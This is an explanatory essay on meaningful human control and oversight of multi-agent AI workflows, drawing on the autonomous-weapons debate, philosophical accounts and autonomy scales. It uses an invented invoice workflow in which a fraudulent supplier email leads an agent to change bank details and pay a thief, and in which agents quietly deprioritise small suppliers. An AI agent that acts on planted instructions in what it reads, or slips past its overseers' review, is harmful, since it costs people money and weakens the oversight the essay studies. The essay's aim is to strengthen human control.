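# Meaningful human control and human agency in workflows run by several AI agents

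## Workflows run by several AI agents, and the idea of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people direct an automated system or merely set it running. Roughly, people have it when the system's behaviour responds to their reasons and someone who understands the system is responsible for what it does. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013, in a debate about weapons that select their own targets. The standard is now relevant to everyday work, because companies give AI systems, sometimes several at once, whole tasks that take many steps.

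### Agents, orchestrators and workflows

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. Most current agents have a large language model at their core, the kind of model that also powers chatbots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, describe how such an agent works as a loop. The model produces a plan for making progress on the task, the agent acts through one of its tools, the outcome comes back as new input, and the loop begins again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, so on this definition it is not an agent. (By "plan" they mean only that the output would count as planning if a person had produced it.)

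The model by itself only produces output. Software around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions, such as running a search or changing a database record, and feeds the results back to the model. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and to extras such as a memory. The harness matters most for controlling an agent because developers can build approval checkpoints into it.

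A multi-agent workflow divides work among several agents that pass results and instructions to one another. Usually one component, the orchestrator, divides the work. It may be an agent or an ordinary program. A person states the task, and the orchestrator splits it into parts and assigns each part to an agent, with instructions. Each agent runs its own loop, calling tools as needed, and passes its result back to the orchestrator or on to the next agent. The orchestrator collects the results, may assign more work, and returns a final result to the person. The person doesn't see the steps in between unless someone has set up a way to show them.

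The agents can be copies of a single design, each with its own instructions and working context. They form a system because one agent's output, whether a message, a structured request or a shared file, changes what another does. Reid and colleagues argue that the system therefore behaves in ways that nobody can fully predict from any single agent's design.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Elsewhere, firms used tightly limited agents to extract information from submitted documents or answer customers' questions. Where they chained several agents together, the agents typically ran one at a time, each handing over to the next.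 These findings are a snapshot from a small circle of contacts in a fast-moving market, but the reason software leads will probably hold for longer. Tests can check a program automatically and errors surface quickly, whereas in a field like law a qualified person has to judge the result. Where no automatic check exists, the person in charge has to do the checking, so it matters a good deal what that person can see and do.

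### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for a person's place in an automated system also comes from the weapons debate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. A weapon with a human *in the loop* selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on the loop* does so without a command, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with the human *out of the loop* does so with no human input.

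The terms carry over easily to office work. If a payment waits for a manager's approval, the manager is in the loop. If it goes out unless the manager stops it, the manager is on the loop. If nobody can stop it, people are out of the loop. One workflow can contain all three arrangements, since the terms apply more naturally to actions than to whole systems.

A human's role on paper may differ from their role in practice. In a review of American policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons with a human technically on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. The same would be true of an office workflow whose override button is on a screen that nobody has open.

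Engineers had been studying the same relation for decades under the name of supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, gave the standard definition in a 1992 book, in which one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer controls some process from moment to moment. Often, the machine either runs by itself while a person checks it from time to time and adjusts it when necessary, or it carries out one instruction, reports back and waits for the next. Robots could not respond properly to every situation, so designers automated what they could and left the remaining problems to the supervisor. The scheme also tolerated slow communications because the machine handled time-critical feedback itself, so a delay only affected how quickly the supervisor could assign tasks and learn whether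 they had succeeded.

A person in charge of a multi-agent workflow is a supervisor in Sheridan's sense. In his scheme, people assign the tasks and judge the reports, but here the orchestrator does much of both. Part of the supervision is therefore automated, and the human supervisor is one step further from the work.

### Where the phrase came from

In 2011 a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note discussed unmanned aircraft that search for a type of target and report what they find to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting such aircraft fire based on their own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of the laws of war. Yet in March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that weapon systems would always be under human control. Article 36, a British weapons-policy campaign group, addressed the mismatch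 a few weeks later.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that "human control" could mean almost anything. Humans would set some parameters for any weapon that anyone envisages, so every weapon would pass if setting parameters were enough. Article 36 asked instead for *meaningful* human control, which requires at least three things. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must initiate the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 applied these requirements to each individual attack, arguing that control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes several attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

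The idea of meaningful human control caught on quickly. According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, many states at a UN meeting in May 2014 welcomed it as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. UNIDIR saw an advantage over terms such as "in the loop" because the new phrase emphasized the quality of control and implicitly made humans responsible for each attack. But it also noted that "meaningful" is subjective, and that people had begun to use the phrase without saying whether they meant control over the weapon, certain of its functions, or each attack. Anyone who promises human control of a business workflow should likewise say whether they mean control over the agents, the day's run, or each payment.

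By 2016, meaningful human control was becoming an idea about artificial intelligence as well as weapons. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, reduced it to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise also applies to buttons that do not launch weapons. Philosophers have since defined meaningful human control for many kinds of automated systems, and Reid and colleagues, writing about agents in ordinary businesses, describe the challenge as preserving "meaningful human oversight and control".

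According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the states in the UN's conventional-weapons convention failed in November 2026 to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They instead gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, without deciding what legal force it would have.

### An invented example: paying invoices

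Consider an invented company that has handed the payment of its suppliers to five agents.

| Agent (invented example) | What it does |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Assigns each incoming invoice, collects results, decides what happens next |
| Intake | Reads the invoice and looks up the supplier in the company's records |
| Matching | Fetches the purchase order and the delivery record and compares them with the invoice |
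| Supplier correspondence | Writes to suppliers about missing or conflicting details and processes their replies |
| Payments | Enters the payment and releases it |

The workflow handles 400 invoices a day. An uncomplicated invoice takes six actions: reading it, looking up the supplier, fetching the order, fetching the delivery record, entering the payment and releasing it. Disputed invoices take more actions and rejected ones take fewer. If the average is also six, the agents perform about 2,400 actions a day, not counting the messages they send one another.

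One supervisor has four hours a day to oversee the work. That is 14,400 seconds, which allows 36 seconds for each invoice or six seconds for each action, with no breaks and no time to look into anything odd. Even a supervisor whose attention never lapsed could not follow everything.

### Why starting the work is not yet control

Every morning the supervisor in the invented company presses a button to start the day's run. Suppose that one morning an invoice lacks its order number, and the correspondence agent writes to the supplier to ask for it. A fraudster who has got into the supplier's mailbox replies with the number and adds that the supplier has changed banks, so the agent updates the account details in the company's records. The matching agent correctly finds that quantities and prices agree. The payments agent then pays the account on record.

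Each agent completed its part, and the supervisor had authorised the run. But the supervisor had never seen a plan that made clear an email could change a bank account, and didn't see the change when it happened, as it was one of 2,400 actions. If the payment left two minutes later, a stop button would have helped only someone who was looking at that invoice during those two minutes.

The morning click falls well short of Article 36's list. It is a positive human action, but it covers 400 invoices at once, and Article 36 wanted one for each attack. The supervisor may well be accountable on paper, but lacked the necessary information and the potential for timely intervention, which Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* later added to the list. A wrong payment is usually easier to put right than a wrong strike, so a company might reasonably settle for less than Article 36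 demanded, but it should be able to say which requirements it is dropping.

Having several agents makes the supervisor's job harder. Reid and colleagues point out that agents work at machine speed, so a failure can spread through a system before a person can step in, and oversight built around human-paced reporting becomes overloaded. They also note that many agents started from one specification can share the same flaw. Companies have long separated duties so that no one person can both initiate and approve a consequential payment. Dividing the work among the five agents in the example may protect less than this separation appears to if they all run on the same model, since an invoice that misleads the intake agent could mislead the matching agent in the same way.

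UNIDIR recorded the opposing view that people can exercise enough control by designing a system to function reliably and predictably, without a human in the loop for each decision. The invented company could have built its workflow so that only a person can change a supplier's bank details. The fraud would then have failed at that step even with nobody watching, and the supervisor would have had more control when clicking to start the workflow each morning, because its limits would have been known. This argument seems right but incomplete. UNIDIR also cautioned that predictable actions do not guarantee predictable outcomes. Paying the account on record was a highly predictable action, but it sent the money to a thief.

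So the value of the click depends on what people decided beforehand and what they can still change afterwards. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feedback that people give when they set up a task, while it runs and after it has finished. A supervisor who only presses start gives minimal feedback at setup and none later. The distinction is useful even to readers who don't fully accept the position the paper argues for, that agents should work with people before anyone aims for full autonomy.

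Requiring the supervisor to approve each of the 2,400 actions would not help either. The company would formally have a human in the loop, but at six seconds per action, the supervisor would be doing very nearly what Roff and Moyes described, pressing a button because a computer had indicated that it was time.

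## Deciding what counts as control

To judge whether the supervisor in the invented company controls the invoice workflow, we need a definition of control stricter than "a person is involved" and looser than "a person does everything". Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have proposed several definitions, which overlap a good deal but differ on who has to be in control, whether control can be exercised before the agents start, and whether someone with bad intentions can have it.

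### Tracking and tracing

Much of the later work starts from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Like Roff and Moyes, the two philosophers thought that a person in the loop could still lack control, since that person might influence only the less important parts of a process. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may misjudge what the machine can do.

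They took their idea of control from the debate about free will. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which requires two things. First, the process that leads to the action must be responsive to reasons, meaning that across a fairly wide range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic who knows they should help someone in trouble in the street but cannot go outside doesn't meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that they accept that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them for it. A brainwashed person doesn't meet this condition, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does, because they chose to rely on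 the coin and can't blame it afterwards.

Fischer and Ravizza were describing processes within one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of the process through which people act, and restated both parts as conditions on the whole system of people and machines.

They called the first condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. "Moral" is meant broadly here, and later writers include plans, norms and goals. "Respond" is adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and means that the system would behave differently if the reasons were different, and would register the change if the relevant facts were different. Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most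 of the wolf pictures and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose the invented company's matching agent checked each invoice against the purchase order but not the delivery record. If every supplier delivered in full for a year, every payment would be correct. But the company's reason for matching is to pay only for goods that arrive, and the agent would not be tracking that reason, because it would also pay in full for half a delivery.

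The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them accountable for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where drivers can't drive responsibly when they crash but are still responsible because the crash traces back to their earlier decision to drink.

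Tracing requires the same person to know the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group satisfies tracing. The same could easily happen when a company buys software. The vendor's engineers may know that a correspondence agent tends to treat plausible emails as genuine, but consider its use the customer's responsibility. The finance manager may accept full responsibility while assuming that the agent checks whether emails are genuine.

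Neither condition guarantees that the system does good. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over the weapon, which is part of why she is culpable.

### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing give a designer something to aim at, but they are a long way from a specification. Four more concrete properties help to close the distance:

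1. People have defined the situations in which the system may operate, including what it ought and ought not to do there, and the AI stays within those bounds. A hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use of it. Likewise, an agent that can edit supplier records can change a bank account, and somebody has to decide whether it should.
2. The people and the AI agents have compatible pictures of the task, of their roles and of one another's abilities. If the supervisor takes "matched" to mean that the goods arrived and the agent uses it to mean that the totals agree, the pictures conflict.
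3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. A supervisor who cannot block a payment should not carry the blame for it.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. For any payment, the company could then name the person whose decision allowed it.

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, object to the first property because nobody can specify in advance all the conditions of a complex environment. They are right, and the boundaries will stay blurred enough that people must sometimes judge whether a case falls inside them. But a company can simplify the environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The invented company could accept invoices and account changes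 only through a portal where suppliers log in, so that its agents meet fewer situations they might mishandle.

### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement, and any suitable person along the chain can satisfy them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focused on the individual overseer. They took the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this concluded that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

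The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. An observer lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A real option still counts even if nobody would want to use it, like halting a whole production line for no reason. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* means being able to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. A sleep-deprived person may lack it, and so may an alert person whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

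They hold that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they use "effective" alone to mean effective enough for the context. They deliberately leave open how much is enough.

The fourth condition, that an overseer's intentions fit the role, departs from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control. An embezzler could configure the invoice agents to pay a shell company, understanding exactly what they will do and knowing that it is his doing. Under their account, the workflow is under meaningful human control, because the agents track his reasons and their behaviour traces back to him. But he is useless as an overseer because his intentions don't fit the role. An organisation needs to ask both whether somebody is in control and whether that person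 is trying to do the job.

Bad intentions needn't be criminal and can arise from conflicting duties or incentives. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must also guard against unfairness. These two duties conflict when the only remedy is to interview apparently weaker candidates. A supervisor whose bonus depends on paying invoices quickly would have a similar conflict. Sterz and colleagues also warn that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through to avoid explaining an intervention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up the four conditions and adds principles of work design, on the view that motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely, though designers can't rule out bad ones.

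An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests how people respond when they lack causal power. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured feelings, and people can be wrong about what they could have changed. But tracing depends on someone seeing the outcome as theirs to answer for, and a supervisor without a real choice seems likely to stop doing so.

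### Controlling a system that nobody operates

Wood (2026) argues that people can still be in control of weapons that operate with the human out of the loop. On that view, someone can still be in control of the invoice run after the supervisor sets it up and goes home.

Wood starts with a thermostat that you set to 72°F in the morning and that heats or cools the office without further instructions. A colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous is coming to a meeting, which is a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat doesn't respond to that reason. Wood says that you still control the thermostat and have simply forgotten your obligations. On this view, a person can meaningfully control a system that doesn't track moral reasons.

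Control can come instead from decisions that people make before the system runs: where it operates, for how long, with what equipment, and what counts as a target. For example, if an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, a responsible commander keeps it away from construction sites. Wood borrows the writer Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. Wood argues that the policy loop is what matters for meaningful human control. A system used this way is "will-extending" because it carries out what its users have decided. Wood contrasts it with a "will-offloading" system, to which people also hand over the decisions.

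This conflicts with tracking less than the thermostat example suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already written that control doesn't require a person to be close to the action in time or space. They also allowed that a system that doesn't respond to many moral reasons can be under control if it responds to the reasons of the people who deploy it, and the thermostat does respond to the one reason its owner gave it. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call the cold office a loss of control or a careless use of it. A similar argument held that following NATO's targeting procedures was enough for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had a more practical reservation about that argument, which was that a commander can follow a procedure faithfully without understanding the weapon.

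Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and excludes systems that keep learning while they operate. An office shouldn't take either condition for granted. An agent built on a language model may not learn during a run, but it reads whatever suppliers send, and its response to an unusual email is much harder to predict than a thermostat's response to cold air. A limit set in advance therefore gives control only if it holds no matter how the agent interprets the email. An office could set such a limit with software that lets only a person change bank details, but not by telling the agent to be careful with them.

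### Oversight in advance, with a return visit

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a form of oversight in which a person sets the terms before the agent acts, inspects what it did, and revises the terms for the next round. They assume that people don't know beforehand everything they want, so setting limits once isn't enough.

Their reason is a dilemma about overseeing agents that take long sequences of small actions. Reviewing every action destroys the autonomy that made the agent worth having, but reviewing only overall patterns may reveal harm after it has happened. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines over a week is easy to justify, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mainly on them. The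 leader cares about supervising students and would reject this pattern, but no single refusal would have revealed it.

Baum and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to an action and narrow, like the reason to decline this meeting. Distal reasons are broader and further away, like a commitment to mentoring. An agent can respond perfectly to the former and fail the latter. So a person has to state the distal reasons before the agent starts, in a form that changes what it does. Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a *normative agenda*, and it has four kinds of content. In the invented company they might look like this:

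| Part of the agenda | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay valid invoices by their due date |
| Authorisation boundaries | No agent may change a supplier's bank details |
| Considerations | Small suppliers depend on prompt payment |
| Escalation triggers | Refer any invoice more than 10% above its order to the supervisor |

The triggers connect this form of oversight to the more familiar kind, in which a person steps in during a run, and Baum and colleagues want both. They also set three requirements for the technology. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, which a flat list of rules does not allow. People with limited time must be able to read the agent's record against the agenda, so a million machine-readable justifications would fail. Their revisions must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect the next round. Baum and colleagues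 argue that if current systems can't meet these requirements, organisations should postpone high-risk uses rather than relax the requirements.

They take seriously the objection that the paperwork could create an illusion of control. A company might write an agenda, hold an inspection every Friday and change nothing. They reply that the requirements make this easier to recognise but don't prevent it. They also concede that the cycle demands regular attention that a person without support won't be able to give.

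A more important limit for the invoice workflow is that their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. They expressly leave aside systems in which agents negotiate jointly, and the question of who is responsible for what emerges from interactions among agents. A company with five agents passing results to one another can use the method, but it shouldn't assume that an agenda that works for each agent also works for the handovers between them.

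### Supervising or working together

Tsamados and colleagues instead locate control in the continuing exchange between people and machines during the work. They define control as whatever people decide and do to keep AI systems performing well, safe, ethical and lawful while in use. They criticize Sheridan's model of supervisory control.

Tsamados and colleagues call stepping in to correct a fault *negative control*. They argue that this suited machines with a narrow range of behaviour but works badly for systems built on large general-purpose models. Such systems process more than a person can follow, and their outputs vary, so the supervisor may not know what an anomaly would look like. These systems also need more human input than older automation did, because people work with them by writing prompts, checking answers and trying again, which already makes the supervisor a participant.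 Tsamados and colleagues therefore favour *positive control*, in which people contribute to the system's behaviour throughout. On this view, control is a product of collaborative agency, in which the people and the AI agents form one multi-agent system and bring about the controlled state together.

They list four things such a team needs. Its members need a shared understanding of the task, the roles and each other's limits. They need channels for reporting changes, including malfunctions and low confidence. They need commitments, meaning that an agent does what it has said it will do, so that a departure stands out as a possible fault or attack. And they need conventions, built up over repeated work, that make behaviour familiar and intervention quicker.

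This is a persuasive description of how people influence capable agents, and a supervisor who discusses the week's payment plan with the orchestrator probably has more control than one who waits for an alarm. However, the argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 empirical studies of human–machine teams, most of which used simulations and games in laboratories, and they note that most such studies involved short tasks. They also acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied whether teaming improves performance and have treated control as a side issue.

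Even if control belongs to the team, the agents in it can't share responsibility. An invoice agent, for example, can't answer to a supplier whose money went to a thief. Teaming describes how people may exercise control, but it doesn't replace tracing, which still requires a particular person who understands the system and answers for it.

### Whose reasons, and what happens when they run out

All these accounts depend on reasons, and people's reasons conflict. In the invented company, the treasurer wants to hold on to cash, the purchasing manager wants to keep suppliers happy, and the tax office wants correct records. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track human reasons, but they deliberately don't say whose. A system can be under meaningful human control while it tracks the reasons of its designers or of legislators and ignores some of its operator's reasons.

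Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, proposed that the relevant reasons are the normative ones, the considerations that actually count in favour of an action, whatever motivates the people involved. That would exclude the embezzler's wish for money. But, as Veluwenkamp also discusses, if a good reason is a reason for everyone, then a system that tracks good reasons isn't tracking any particular person's reasons, and we can't use tracking to identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that roles determine this. The duty to protect a supplier's bank details falls on the accounts supervisor because of that person's position, even if anyone could see the point of it. This works where the company has defined the roles clearly, though roles can also conflict, and then a person has to decide which prevails.

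Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a harder objection. To satisfy tracking, a system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance. But sometimes the reasons make more than one option acceptable and don't settle which to choose. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin.

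Suppose the company can pay only one of two suppliers on Friday. One is a small firm that badly needs the money, and the other offers a discount for early payment. Even if the agents knew everything relevant, there might be no single right answer.

Kozlovski examines three ways of organising reasons and finds that none solves this problem. Restricting the system to normative reasons doesn't help, because the reasons that fail to settle the choice are often normative ones. It also raises awkward questions, such as whether a self-driving car should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino. Defining a permitted domain leaves unsettled choices inside the domain. The third approach ranks reasons by how proximal or distal they are and lets the more distal ones prevail, so that safety overrides an impulse to speed. But supporting a small supplier and saving the company money are both broad,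 long-term aims, so it's hard to see how distance alone would rank them.

Kozlovski leaves the remedy to future work but describes two positions that philosophers have taken. One is to choose a more precise version of the criterion, somewhat arbitrarily, and apply it. The other is Ruth Chang's view that people facing such choices can create a reason for one option by committing themselves to it. If Chang is right, people decide what they stand for when they make these choices. An agent that picks the discount on Friday has read the company's reasons correctly, but it has made a choice that nobody in the company made. In consequential cases, it seems sensible to refer the choice to a person or have a person set the priority beforehand.

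### Control without agency

Human agency is a person's capacity to set the aims of the work and shape its course by their own judgement. A person can have either agency or control without the other, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because they often occur together.

Suppose the finance director has told the agents to minimise the average time to payment, and the supervisor may block any payment but may not change that aim. The supervisor understands the workflow, has a working veto, stays attentive and wants to prevent harm, which satisfies all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Tracking can hold too, because the agents respond to the director's reasons. Yet the agents may lower the average by clearing simple invoices first and leaving small suppliers with complicated ones to wait. The supervisor cannot correct this by blocking payments, because the delays result from an aim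 that the supervisor has no say in.

The director may be in the opposite position, with a kind of agency that comes from full authority over the aims, but no way to tell whether the agents follow them.

Not everyone who oversees a system needs to set its aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that an automated car should follow society's traffic rules and perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. Similarly, a clerk shouldn't invent payment policy. But somebody must have made that policy using their own judgement, and the person who sees its effects every day needs a way to get it changed. Otherwise the vendor's default settings will determine the aims. Tsamados and colleagues also cite research in which people's sense of agency fell as automation increased, and they warn that people may disengage morally from what the system does. Feeling a sense of agency doesn't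 prove that a person has any real say, but losing it is a bad sign in someone whose job is to care about the outcome.

### A test in five questions

The accounts agree on enough to support a short test of a person's control over a workflow:

1. Does the person know the aim and the plan?
2. Can they foresee the effects?
3. Can they change the course of the work in time?
4. Do they have reason to do so?
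5. Does someone who understands the system answer for the result?

The third question covers agency as well as the veto, because changing the course includes changing the aims and limits. Acting "in time" depends partly on whether the person still has any attention left to act with. The fourth question covers both motive and incentive. All the answers are matters of degree, and higher stakes call for better ones, but a plain no to any question is hard to make up for with better answers to the others. For example, foreseeing a wrong payment doesn't give a supervisor control if they can't prevent it, and a supervisor who can't recognise a wrong payment will prevent it only by luck.

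We can apply the test to two supervisors in the invented company, one who presses "start" each morning and another who maintains an agenda like the one above and revises it every Friday.

| Question | Presses start (invented) | Sets limits and revises the plan (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the aim and plan? | Knows that the agents pay invoices, but not by what steps | Wrote or approved the purposes, and has read the plan |
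| Foresees the effects? | Doesn't know that an email can change a bank account | Has removed that possibility, and looks for patterns such as late payment of small suppliers |
| Can change the course in time? | Can stop the run, but would have to notice one payment among 400 | Receives flagged invoices before payment, and can change the rules for the next run |
| Has reason to? | Little, if the company judges the job by invoices cleared | Yes, if the company also counts errors caught and suppliers treated fairly |
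| Someone answers? | The supervisor in name, without the understanding | The supervisor, for the agenda and its inspection |

The first supervisor doesn't have control. The company still might, if a systems manager elsewhere understands the agents, has set sound limits and accepts responsibility for them. In that case the company should stop describing the supervisor as the safeguard and apply the test to the manager.

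The second supervisor does much better and doesn't have to read all 2,400 actions. If the triggers refer 20 of the day's 400 invoices and the supervisor spends two of the four available hours on them, each invoice gets six minutes, which is enough time to call a supplier. The other two hours are free for reading records and revising the agenda.

This depends on the triggers working, and having several agents again makes them less reliable. Suppose the agenda requires the agents to refer every new supplier to the supervisor, but the intake agent mistakes a new firm for an existing one with a similar name and passes on the wrong label. The other four agents then handle the invoice as the agenda requires for a familiar supplier, so the supervisor never sees it. A check that ignored the label and compared the tax number on the invoice with the company's own records would have caught the mistake.

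## Choosing which decisions people keep and how many agents one person can supervise

The supervisor who works from an agenda can spend six minutes on a difficult invoice only because someone decided to let the agents handle most of the others alone. A company making that decision must work out which choices matter enough for a person to keep, then check that the person has time to make them properly. Engineers have been drawing up scales to help with the first step since the 1970s. Roboticists have a simple formula for the second, but it works less well when the agents depend on one another.

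### Automating one function at a time

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Near the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the person approves. One level higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.

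The whole invoice workflow would be hard to rate with a single number on this scale, because a company might let software read invoices but not release large payments. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can have its own degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the invented company, the intake agent might fetch records and the matching agent compare them automatically, while a person decides on large invoices and the payments agent releases what that person approves.

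Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice mainly by how it affects people, because automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Their main criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next), complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

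One reason to put people first when dividing work with agents is that a person can keep a decision but lose the understanding needed to make it. Suppose the matching agent in a payment workflow reports only "matched" or "not matched". The supervisor still decides on every large payment but has only the agent's verdict to go on, because the company has automated the work that would have helped the supervisor understand the payment.

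The four functions fit AI agents imperfectly. An agent built on a language model may read an email, interpret it and choose a response in a single step, so a company can automate these functions to different degrees only where the software around the language model separates them. None of the four functions covers setting the aims of the work. The four-function model also describes how people interact with a system and has no separate category for what agents pass to one another.

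### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels based on the user's role.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request, or suggests an action and waits | Plans and directs all the work |
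| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Pauses the agent, comments and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs permission | Approves or rejects, and supplies things like passwords |
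| 5. Observer | Does everything and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the logs and can shut everything down |

On this view, autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has the same tools at all five levels and gets the same request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A user acting as an operator does the research and gets suggested search terms from the agent. A consultant reviews the agent's plan and can have a step removed. An approver also sees the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for comments on it.

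Whether a person acts as a consultant or an approver affects their agency. Before writing a report, an agent asks a consultant what the report should be like, whereas it asks an approver to confirm a format it has already chosen. The approver can reject that format and get alternatives, but the agent has still framed the choice.

Feng and colleagues think the operator's role suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver's role suits work with many low-stakes decisions. Collaboration suits tasks where the agent is unreliable or people value doing part of the work themselves. They expect the risks of fully autonomous agents to outweigh the benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for closed test environments and tasks where human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

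The scale defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a workflow with several agents can be another AI agent. In the invented company, the orchestrator is the payments agent's user. The payments agent could therefore be at level 4, with the orchestrator approving every large payment, without a person ever seeing one. A company that adopts this scale should check whether each agent's approver is a person.

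Feng and colleagues also expect a system to work better with agents at a mixture of autonomy levels, or with several collaborative agents, than with every agent at the same extreme. They don't test this prediction. If every agent needs an operator, all of them wait for instructions. If every agent needs only an observer, the agents may communicate so little that people find the system hard to steer or audit.

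The level numbers don't carry over from one scale to another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3. This could cause mistakes because organisations are starting to attach rules to the numbers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. A policy that requires extra checks "from level 3" is ambiguous unless it names the scale.

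### What workers want to keep

Neither of these scales accounts for what workers want to hand over. Shao and colleagues (2025) asked workers about this in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Their Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction from the others, with higher numbers meaning more human involvement. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H2 it needs a person at a few key points, and at H3 the person and agent are equal partners. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

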